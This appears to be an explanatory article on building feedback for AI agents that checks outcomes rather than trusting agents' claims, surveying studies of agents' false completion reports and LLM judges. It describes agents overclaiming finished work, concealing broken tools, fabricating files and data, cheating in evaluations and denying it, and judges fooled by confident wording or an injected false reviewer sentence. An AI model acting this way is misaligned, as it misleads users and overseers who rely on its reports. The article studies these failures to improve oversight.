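# Designing feedback for AI agents that rests on outcomes, not on the agent's claims

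## What feedback to an agent is, and what a claim of improvement is

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools over many steps. It can edit files, query a database or change a customer's record, and it usually ends with a message about what it did. Feedback to an agent is any signal about its work that changes what it does next, such as a reward during training, a check that blocks a run from ending, or a written correction that the agent reads before later tasks. The designer can base this signal on the state of the world after the agent has acted, or on the agent's self-report, which is what it says about its own work.

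An agent's claim can easily differ from the outcome, because the agent can say it changed a database without changing it, or change it without saying so.

### How an agent runs

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (many developers say "harness"), turns some of that text into action. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this cycle for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model an instruction and a list of tools. The model replies with text, a request to use a tool (a tool call), or both. The scaffold runs the tool and sends back the result, and the model picks its next step. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, and the scaffold passes that message to the user.

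In the guide's worked example, a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works correctly. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the two relevant files, edits one, and reruns the tests, and all three pass. Its final message is "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

That message is true, but the run ended because the model made no further tool call. If the model had written the same sentence right after the three failures, the loop would still have stopped, unless the developer had added a check. The scaffold would also have labelled the result "success", which means that the model finished normally and did not run out of turns or money.

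Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the complete record of a run, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. The environment is whatever the agent's tools can change. A flight-booking agent may end by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. In the transcript, the scaffold records which tools ran and what they returned, and the model writes the rest. The scaffold's part, the action log, does not depend on the agent's account of itself.

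A completion claim is a self-report that a task, or a step of it, is done. When the environment contradicts the claim, the result is a false success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. An agent that fails and reports the failure has produced an honest failure. An overclaim is something else again: a report of work that the agent's own action log shows it did not do, such as a test run that never took place. (Usage varies. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots by writing code, uses "overclaim" for what is here a false success.)

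An agent can also reach its goal without reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied embodied agents, models that move about and handle objects, which had to file a report when they finished. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 episodes but never filed the report in 201 of them, mostly continuing to navigate instead. A missing claim is therefore weak evidence that the work wasn't done, so *CodeActionBench* counts runs that hit their budget before the agent made any claim separately from runs with a wrong claim.

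### Where feedback acts

An agent first receives feedback in training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, and a training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, according to how well each attempt scored. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the field for the research organisation Epoch AI, explain that an RL environment supplies the tools and the setting, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task in the environment has an instruction and a grader. The grader might run the repository's tests or compare the agent's table with a reference solution. It can also be an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the attempt against written criteria.

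The model learns from differences between attempts. Barber and Denain note that some common algorithms compare several attempts at the same task and get no signal when every attempt earns the same score. Training therefore strengthens whatever separates the high-scoring attempts from the low-scoring ones. If two attempts leave the database in the same state and the grader gives the point to the one with the more assured closing message, training strengthens assured closing messages.

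After training, the scaffold can provide feedback when the agent tries to stop. By default there may be no outside check. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that an ordinary Claude Code run stops when Claude judges that it has finished or needs more information. A user can instead set a goal, such as a homepage score of 90 on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages. Each time the agent tries to stop, a separate model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work until the condition holds or the permitted number of tries runs out. A developer can also install a hook, which Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* defines as a command that the scaffold runs at a fixed point, whether or not the model would have chosen to run it. A hook at the stopping point could rerun the tests. These checks change the current run but not the model's weights.

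A standing correction is meant to carry over into later tasks. It has to be written down, because the model does not remember the conversation in which someone corrected it. Anthropic's guide to memory in Claude Code explains that the model starts each session with a fresh context, then reads instruction files written by people and notes it wrote itself based on corrections. The guide warns that the notes are "context, not enforced configuration", that the model follows long files less reliably, and that it may follow either of two conflicting instructions. To block an action whatever the model decides, the guide recommends a hook.

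A correction may also be recorded in a ticket, an entry in a tracking system that stays open until someone closes it. A reward is over once the training procedure has applied it, and a blocked completion is over when the run ends, but a note or a ticket stays until someone decides it is no longer needed. The agent's claim that it has improved is often the first apparent reason to remove the note or close the ticket.

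### Four kinds of claim

Agents' assurances differ in what would have to be true for them to be worth anything. It helps to sort them:

1. The work is done. ("I have booked your flight.")
2. The work was checked. ("I opened the page and the button works.")
3. I am confident, or I understand. ("I see exactly why this broke.")
4. I have learned and will act differently. ("Next time I will run the tests before I report.")

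The outcome shows whether an agent's claim that the work is done is true. If an agent says it made a reservation, someone with access to the database can immediately check whether the reservation exists. But not everything stored in a database is an outcome. In AppWorld, one of the two benchmarks that Advani studied, agents finish by writing a status of "success" or "fail" into a database, and two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail". That status is still a self-report. The same problem may affect the sample refund task in Anthropic's guide to evals, whose grader expects a ticket marked "resolved" and a refund marked "processed". If the agent can mark the ticket itself, "resolved" is little better evidence than the agent's statement that it resolved the ticket. The "processed" mark is stronger evidence, provided that the payment system sets it.

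An agent's claim to have checked something can be tested against the action log, which shows whether the agent made the tool call that the check requires, whether it did so after its last change to the work, and what the call returned. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends tests of this form for agents. In its example, which involves a question about live weather, the test looks for a web search by the agent instead of matching the wording of the answer. Confirming the check doesn't establish whether the work is done, because work can be wrong despite a check or right without one.

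Claims of confidence and understanding are harder to check. No single outcome can confirm "I am 90% sure", but a long record could, if about nine in ten of the jobs on which the agent gave that figure turned out well. "I understand" is harder still to check because it refers to no quantity or event. The closest observable evidence is performance on new cases that an agent without the understanding would get wrong, and measuring that performance doesn't require the claim.

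An agent that says it has learned is claiming that something lasting has changed and that it will act differently in future. The first claim can be checked by looking for a change in the weights, a stored note, or the scaffold. Apologising mid-conversation does not change an agent's weights, and the most the agent can usually do is write a note, if its scaffold provides somewhere to put one. The note is weak evidence of changed behaviour, because agents don't reliably follow notes. The second claim can only be tested on later tasks of the same kind, which have not happened yet when the agent makes it. Anthropic also points out in its guide to evals that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. Even if the agent does better on those later tasks, then, the improvement might come entirely from a hook that an engineer added in the meantime.

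### An illustration: the missing refunds

Companies already sell agents that handle refunds. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports on a launch by Amazon's cloud division. The example that follows, including its figures, is invented.

A shop runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders, issue refunds through a payment tool and write to customers. An auditor compares 50 of its conversations with the table in the shop's database that lists every refund. In 10 conversations, the agent told the customer it had issued a refund, but the table has no record of one. A supervisor opens a ticket and corrects the agent. The agent replies, "You're right, and I apologise. I now verify every refund before I confirm it."

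What should close the ticket?

The reply is a promise about the future, though its present tense makes it sound like a claim that work was checked. No refund conversation has taken place since the correction, so the agent has not verified anything yet. If the scaffold stored no note of the correction, the agent will start the next conversation without it. Ten customers are still waiting for their money. All of this would be true even if the reply were sincere, in whatever sense a language model's reply can be.

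### The talk-only test

A simple test of whether words can satisfy a method of closing feedback is to change what the agent says while holding everything else fixed, including the tool calls, their results and the state of the database. If the verdict changes, words can satisfy the method.

Suppose first that the supervisor decides whether to close the ticket based only on the agent's reply. The supervisor closes it if the agent writes "I now verify every refund" but leaves it open if the agent writes "I don't see a problem here", even though the refund table is identical in both cases.

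An LLM judge that reads the agent's reply has no other evidence, though it looks more rigorous because it may apply criteria such as whether the agent acknowledges the error and commits to a specific remedy. Even without testing the judge, we can therefore conclude that either it gives every possible reply the same verdict, which makes it useless, or some change of wording would change its verdict.

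When a judge sees more than the reply, it takes an experiment to tell whether the agent's claims still sway it, and in the two experiments here they did. Advani ran what amounts to a talk-only test on judges that read whole conversations. He took 50 honest failures and had a model rewrite only the closing message to confidently report success, leaving the tool calls and the reward unchanged. In one case, "I'm unable to process this refund" became a statement that the refund had gone through. Two LLM judges each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 conversations that had explicit markers of failure. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale in judges of web-browsing agents, which passed more failed runs when the researchers rewrote only the agents' stated reasoning.

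A judge with access to the database may still not base its verdict on what it finds there. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could run queries and inspect files. One false sentence, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict, overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been transferred correctly, and then failed the run anyway. The false sentence came from a supposed reviewer rather than the agent, so this is not quite a test of how the agent's own claims affect a judge. But when the researchers placed the sentence inside the agent's run, it still had roughly half its effect.

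The remaining option is to query the refund table and check whether each customer the shop owes a refund has a matching row. The result doesn't depend on what the agent tells the supervisor. Salesforce recommends the same approach for its own agent benchmark, reasoning that anyone who wanted to verify a refund would inspect the billing system rather than reread the chat.

In this case, though, what the agent says is part of the fault, because it told customers something false. If the query covers only conversations in which the agent announced a refund, the agent can bring the count of mismatches to zero by never announcing one. That is a real improvement for customers who would otherwise have heard a falsehood, and the supervisor did want the agent to change what it tells them. But it does nothing for a customer who is owed money. Whoever applies the test therefore has to separate what the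 agent says to customers, which is part of its work, from what it says about its work to the person holding the ticket. They also have to write the criterion so that it specifies whether the ticket is about false announcements, missing refunds or both.

On the day of the correction, the query can already show whether the ten customers have since received their refunds. Checking whether the agent now behaves differently requires new conversations to compare with the table.

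## How much an agent's report of finished work is worth as evidence

A completion claim is good evidence if an agent makes it after successes but not after failures. If an agent claims success at the end of every run, the claim adds no information beyond the agent's overall success rate. The figure to look for is therefore the share of failed runs that end in a claim of success. Researchers have measured shares from 3% to 76%, on very different tasks and agents.

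### False claims after failed runs

The largest count comes from Advani, who collected 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench. In this benchmark, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. A run succeeds if the environment ends in the state the task specifies. Agents built on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

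Advani sorted the failures by their closing messages, using a program that searched for phrases suggesting success, like "successfully", and phrases suggesting failure, like "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". It found 616 false successes (36% of the failures) and 753 honest failures. The other 361 messages matched both sets of phrases or neither. A manual check of 200 sorted runs agreed with the program on 91.5%. But the program didn't check individual sentences against the database. If an agent truthfully reported a refund in a run that failed because it also got an address wrong, the run could count as a false success. It's safest to treat the 616 as failed runs that ended with a claim of success, some of which may have been partly true.

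The rate depended heavily on the setting. In the airline and retail tasks, 45 to 48% of failures were false successes. In telecom it was 3%, or 15 of 442 failed runs. The telecom customer, unlike the other two, can check the state of the environment independently of the agent. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build outside checks, but it is weak evidence that checking made the agent more honest. Only one of the three domains works this way, it differs from the others in other ways too, and Advani offers the link as a hypothesis. The customer may also have told the agent when a fix had not worked, which would have made the agent better informed but no more honest.

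The share of failures that were false successes varied as much between models as between settings. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it acts. The extra reasoning did not help; in the runs Advani inspected, the Qwen model reasoned that the requested action should have worked and then reported that it had.

The 76% figure comes from the same study's second benchmark, AppWorld, where agents do chores in simulated email, payment and music apps and record their own verdict. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict, agents marked 1,425 as a "success". The sample covers only four models, all now old (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder). Advani also had to exclude the two agent designs that never recorded a failure and every run that stopped without a verdict. The figure shows how bad self-assessment can get,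 but it isn't an estimate for current agents.

*CodeActionBench* tests newer models on a harder perceptual problem. The agents control a simulated robot and have to judge from camera images and the robot's own feedback whether they have succeeded. A hidden program checks the physical result, and the agent never sees the verdict. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts (15%). Claude Opus 5 claimed success in 13 of 38 failed attempts (34%) with the benchmark's own scaffold and in 11 of 41 (27%) with Claude Code.

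Those percentages make the agents look slightly better than they should, because many failed attempts hit a budget limit before the agent could claim anything. Among the failed attempts in which the agent did give a verdict, Opus 5 was wrong about half the time with either scaffold, and Astra was wrong in 3 of 17. These samples are small, but an agent's admission of failure is still much better evidence than its claim of success. The three configurations reported failure 42 times, and 40 of those reports were correct.

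### What a claim adds to the success rate

How far should a claim of success move someone who reads it? Three quantities settle this. Let *s* be the agent's success rate on tasks of this kind, *c* the share of successes that it claims, and *f* the share of failures that it claims as successes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a claimed success is real is

*s* × *c* / (*s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

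The top line counts true claims, and the bottom line counts all claims, true and false.

If agents on tau2-bench claimed success every time they succeeded, they made 8,146 true claims and 616 false ones, so a claim was right 93% of the time. The overall success rate was 82.5%, so a claim in the closing message made success about ten percentage points more likely. If the 361 unclear messages also count as claims, only 89% of claims were right.

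The domains differ in ways the average doesn't show. In the airline tasks, a claim of success raises the probability that the agent succeeded from 78% to about 89%, and the retail figures are almost the same. In telecom, it raises the probability from 89% to 99.6%, because false claims were so rare there.

A claim of success is much weaker evidence when the agent usually fails and usually claims success anyway. Suppose an agent succeeds at 40% of its tasks and, like the AppWorld agents, claims success in 75.8% of its failures. A claim then raises the chance of success from 40% to 47%, so a reader who trusts it will still be wrong more often than right. The actual AppWorld results were worse. According to Advani's tables, the two agent designs recorded "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those records were false. This means 29% of the recorded successes were real, compared with a 24% success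 rate across all runs with a verdict.

*CodeActionBench* reports how often agents claimed success, so the same calculation can be done without assuming that they claim every success. GPT-6 Astra's claims were right in 54 of 57 cases (95%), compared with an overall success rate of 73%. Opus 5's claims were right 73% of the time with either scaffold, compared with overall success rates of 49% and 45%.

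The table below applies the formula to other combinations, again assuming that agents claim every success. Its values are only illustrative because it mixes rates from different studies.

| Success rate | 15% of failures claimed as successes | 36% claimed | 76% claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 69% | 48% | 31% |
| 40% | 82% | 65% | 47% |
| 82.5% | 97% | 93% | 86% |

The lower success rates are realistic for long tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 coding agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By type of work, the estimates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. So the same report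 of finished work from the same agent can deserve trust on one job and very little on the next. It tends to be worth least on long, difficult work, where checking takes the most effort and a reader would most like to rely on it.

### Reports of work that never took place

An agent's report can be false about how the work was done even when nobody has established whether the result is good. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, retells a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to go through one by one. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

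In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) turned this situation into a benchmark, OverclaimBench. They wrote five review jobs of 100 to 519 files each, such as a security audit of a billing service, a release check on payments software and the vetting of a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files for a job fit within the amount of text that each of the main models can hold at once, so lack of room could not excuse a partial review. In their prompts, they put no pressure on the agents to cheat and asked each one to state how it had scoped its review. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs in total.

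The researchers measured coverage from the action log. They counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to it within the collection had appeared in a tool's output, to the main agent or to any helper. An LLM judge then classified what the final report conveyed about coverage. The judge was given the measured coverage and had only to interpret the report's wording, so the agent's confidence could not change the file count.

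Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. The report misled the user in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. About 53% of the incomplete runs ended with an explicit claim to have read everything, an overclaim in the strict sense, and another 27% ended with a report that did not mention the unopened files. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim but often failed to mention unopened files, so checking only for false statements would make its reports seem much more reliable than they were.

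Agents covered every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if they claimed full coverage in all 366 complete runs, the claim would have been true only 47% of the time.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four defects in each job's files to see whether the skipped reading mattered. Runs that overclaimed missed 58% of the defects, while runs that covered every file missed 32%. The difference came from the skipped reading, not the overclaim itself. Agents found 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% when they had not. Runs that openly admitted partial coverage missed the most, 77%, but their users knew that the review had gaps, while users who received an overclaim had no reason to look again.

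The researchers tested whether adding more agents would help in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models. In half the runs, they required the main agent to hand substantial parts of the job to subagents, which are additional agents it starts and directs. In the other half, they prohibited this.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files covered, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
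| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

With subagents required, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. The last row compares two groups of incomplete reviews that are not alike, so the apparent loss of honesty that Smyth and colleagues emphasise may not be real. Requiring subagents turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and those that stayed incomplete (only six for Opus 5) may have been the ones most likely to mislead anyway. A user would be better off with the subagents, as long as the user didn't take the improved coverage as a reason to trust the remaining claims.

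OverclaimBench was built to be demanding. It reports that simpler collections of files did not reliably bring out the behaviour, and that its jobs were developed mainly against Claude Opus. The 67.9% rate therefore applies to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that were impossible because the tool for reading a file was broken, the file held nothing relevant, or the document to download did not exist. An honest agent would report the problem. On average, the models gave an answer without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of cases when the reading tool was broken and in 76% when the file was irrelevant.

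When asked to download a file that did not exist, the models fabricated one and passed it off as real in 45% of cases on average. Guo and colleagues did not count a fabrication if the agent gave any hint, in its reply or in the file, that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 scored zero on this task because it labelled the files it made up, which it did often. But when its reading tool was broken, it concealed the failure 62.5% of the time, so good conduct on one kind of failure did not carry over to another. The models date from 2025. Every task was built to fail, so the study measures what agents do once they are stuck but not how often they get stuck in ordinary work.

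### Judges that read the whole run

If an agent's own claim is weak evidence, a designer might have an LLM judge read the run and check whether the claim is true. Advani tested this with five judge models on a balanced sample of about 300 tau2-bench runs. Each judge assessed whether the agent had completed the task and rated its confidence in that verdict, and Advani combined the two into a suspicion score.

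He measured the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The measure does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm.

Depending on the condition, the judges saw the whole run, the run without its closing message, or only the customer's requests and the tools' outputs. Two further prompts instructed them to apply a checklist or to go through the run step by step. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's task specification, with the list of expected actions, which the agent never had.

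| Judge | Whole run | No closing message | Checklist | Agent's text removed | Step by step | With specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | – |

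No judge scored above 0.65 under any condition, and most scored close to chance. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the closing message.

Advani also compared the judges' scores for false successes with their scores for honest failures. Neither kind of run had completed the task, so a judge that scored only the outcome would rate them alike, with an AUROC near 0.5. The actual values were between 0.18 and 0.30, which means the judges consistently rated the honest failures as worse. If such a judge supplied the reward in training, an agent that had failed would get more reward for claiming success than for admitting the failure.

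Advani concludes that the judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion. With the three judges he checked for this, runs with assertive wording scored 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion than runs with the wording of failure, whatever the outcome. The earlier rewriting experiment supports him, since changing only the closing message reversed some verdicts. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the judges also did poorly on AppWorld, where they saw only a list of tool calls and none of the agent's text. GPT-4o reached at best 0.54 there, even after a hint that an agent cannot complete a task requiring changes by only reading data. The judges seem to have taken long sequences of calls as a sign of success. It looks as though they often couldn't tell from the record whether the final state was right, and relied on signs of effort instead.

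All five judges are now old models, and a current one might well do better. They also couldn't query the database, so the experiment is evidence against using a judge that has to infer the outcome from a transcript.

Much simpler classifiers did better than the judges on the same material. Advani trained them on the frequencies of words and word pairs in the runs, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen. When the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. However, half of the flagged runs were false alarms, and the classifier did much worse when he trained it on airline runs and applied it to retail ones, or the reverse. It also learned from the language agents use now. Rewriting the closing message of an honest failure changed its verdict in 10 of 50 cases, so it fails the talk-only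 test, as the judges do. People can use it to choose which runs to inspect first, but they shouldn't rely on it to determine whether the work is done.

### Asking the agent, and evidence from real use

Another easy check is to question the agent afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this in cybersecurity tests where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, under rules that limit what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or probing the test software. When asked whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not reliably acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model named the action but called it permitted. AISI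 says this may reflect genuine misunderstanding of the rules. Even so, an agent that says "I did not cheat" may have cheated by the designer's definition but not by its own.

Rates from real use look lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. This is lower than the benchmark figures partly because it is a share of all sessions, including those that went well, and counts only severe cases. Over all runs, the tau2-bench rate is 616 out of 9,876, or about 6%. The rate over all sessions is useful for estimating how often an agent will mislead someone in a working week, while the rate among failures is more relevant to judging a claim about a task that may well have failed.

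Developers acknowledge the problem too. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models (the reports that accompany a model's release) include a score for false completion claims, and that the card for Opus 5 warns that the model may pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. In September 2026 OpenAI also published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Constantin (2026) describes them in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. Because the six incidents were selected, they show that this happens with a leading developer's models but not how often.

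### Why agents claim success they have not had

To decide whether to believe an agent's claim, a reader mainly needs to know how often such claims are false. A designer who wants to reduce false claims also needs to know their cause, because giving an agent a better view of the result would help if it misjudges its work but not if it disregards what it sees.

An agent that wrongly reports success may do so for at least three reasons. It may have honestly misjudged the result. It may end its runs with a success message out of habit, because the tasks it finished in training usually ended that way. Or training may have taught it to make work look finished. Ryan Greenblatt calls this last tendency "apparent-success-seeking" in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay based mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

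Greenblatt reports that on large tasks that are hard to check, the models skipped parts and then presented the work as complete. They tended to skip the parts where they were most likely to fail visibly. One agent ran a script to set up new machines, received errors showing that the script had failed, and reported only that the task was done. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, agents made up excuses such as nonexistent time constraints. Greenblatt thinks the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks whose graders cannot easily distinguish good work from work that looks good. He suspects the models are acting on a jumble of learned heuristics and motivated reasoning rather than a deliberate plan. He warns that he uses the models on unusually hard tasks with little supervision, where these problems are most common.

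Some false reports of success are honest mistakes. In *CodeActionBench*, agents had to judge a physical arrangement from images, which they could get wrong without any special motive. Smyth and colleagues describe a subtler example, in which agents reviewing mathematical proofs approved a defective one. The agents restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form, apparently without noticing the difference, and then said they had checked the argument line by line. An agent that sees what it expects to see will report success sincerely, if agents can be sincere.

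But misjudgement could explain the rest only if it were strangely one-sided. The three *CodeActionBench* configurations claimed success in 27 failed attempts and reported failure in only 2 successful ones. An optimistic bias in perception could explain that imbalance, but it less easily explains the logs that Guo and colleagues collected, in which an agent searched for a drug dose, got back "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. In OverclaimBench, too, the agent's context recorded which files it had opened. An agent that had lost track of its reading should claim completeness mostly when it had nearly finished, yet runs that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as runs that had read almost all of it.

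It is harder to distinguish habit from apparent-success-seeking, because most of the evidence fits both. Guo and colleagues found that three models concealed failures less often, by 22.5 to 40 percentage points, when the instructions no longer demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. A fixed format leaves no obvious place to report a problem, so the result could reflect either a habit of completing the form or a learned preference for whatever a grader accepts. Explicit instructions not to guess and to report anomalies also reduced concealment, by 33 to 48 points, but did not eliminate it. That reduction counts against simple misjudgement, since an instruction to report a failure can only help an agent that can notice one.

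The fabricated files look like better evidence for apparent-success-seeking, because a habit of writing cheerful closing messages would not lead an agent to forge a document. But Guo and colleagues suggest a more innocent explanation. Tool errors reach the agent as short lines of text with no penalty attached, so the agent may treat them as minor glitches, continue as though the step had worked, and fill in the missing file as it would a missing word.

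Task difficulty should help distinguish faking from carelessness or habit, but the evidence conflicts. Greenblatt reports to Redwood Research's readers that overselling is worst on the hardest tasks, which fits a tendency to fake what the agent can't do. Advani's AppWorld results show the opposite trend, with agents claiming success in 88% of failed runs on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success also stopped sooner, after an average of 23 tool calls, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. That looks more like carelessness or habit. But the AppWorld models were much older than Greenblatt's and trained differently, so both results may be right.

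Greenblatt observes that an agent that has just presented incomplete work as finished will usually admit it when asked, "did you complete the full instructions?" The agent evidently could have found out that the work was incomplete, but the admission doesn't show that it was aware of this when it wrote the report. The question may have prompted it to recheck the record, or just to agree with a user who sounded doubtful. A simple control would be to ask the same question after runs in which the agent did complete everything. If it also says that work is incomplete, its admission is as uninformative as its original claim.

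Evidence about training would be more direct. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, its 2025 reasoning model, to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This supports Greenblatt's account for one model, but it relies on OpenAI's word. Establishing the cause more generally would require training otherwise identical models, some with graders that check the reported work and some with graders that don't, then comparing the models' reports on tasks they failed. OverclaimBench tested only models that had already been trained, and Smyth and colleagues leave the question of cause open.

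## Whether stated confidence, reasons and lessons learned predict behaviour

Agents also make claims about themselves, including how sure they are, why they chose an answer, how they would behave in some situation, and what they have learned from a mistake. A researcher can't look up the truth of these claims in a database. But each claim implies something about behaviour, so the researcher can treat it as a prediction and count how often it comes true.

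### Confidence

An agent's stated confidence can be too high on average, or it can be equally high for work that succeeds and work that fails. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results over many jobs. Anyone with a record of past jobs can correct confidence figures that are consistently too high, but not figures that are unrelated to the outcome.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found both faults in coding agents. Agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually touch several files. A second agent built on the same model then read each finished change, without being able to run it, and estimated the chance that it worked. The last column below gives the AUROC of these estimates, where 0.5 again means guessing.

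| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were 2 to 3.5 times too high and nearly useless for finding the bad changes. The assessor was a fresh copy of the model, so it had no earlier claim of its own to defend.

The estimates also depended heavily on when the researchers asked. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through the runs, 17% at three quarters, and 61% for the finished change. Confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop was little use as a warning. Agents asked before any work began predicted success slightly better than those that saw the finished change, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64. With only 100 tasks, that difference could be due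 to chance. If it is real, seeing a plausible-looking change may have made the assessors overconfident.

Asking several models whether a task will succeed doesn't make the prediction reliable. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Kaddour and colleagues had more success when they told the assessor to look for bugs before giving a figure. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. But for GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad changes alike. A simple statistical correction based on known results shrank the gap to 1 point without making GPT any better at telling good changes from bad. An agent that answered "35%" every time would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its answers wouldn't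 help anyone decide which changes to inspect. For Claude and Gemini, the search for bugs lowered confidence more on failures than on successes, as a designer would want, but the sample was too small to establish the effect.

Newer models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chances of solving command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its chances by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

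These coding runs lasted at most about 15 minutes, and longer work may be harder to predict. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents doing long research tasks and found that confidence partway through did not reliably predict the outcome. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so low confidence might apply to an approach the agent was about to drop.

Training can make stated confidence more informative. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched the outcome of each attempt. The AUROC of its confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. Some of the gain came from simple cues, since confidence tends to be more informative near the end of a run. In two of the environments, a predictor that used only how far the run had got and how much the agent had written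 did better than the agent. The rest of the gain was mostly knowledge of which tasks the agent tends to fail. A person reading a report of finished work would want to know whether that attempt was good, but the agent found it much harder to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

### Reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning is faithful, meaning it mentions what influenced the answer, a designer could read it to find out why an agent did something.

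Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasons reveal what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. They exclude cases where the answer stayed the same, because there was no influence to disclose.

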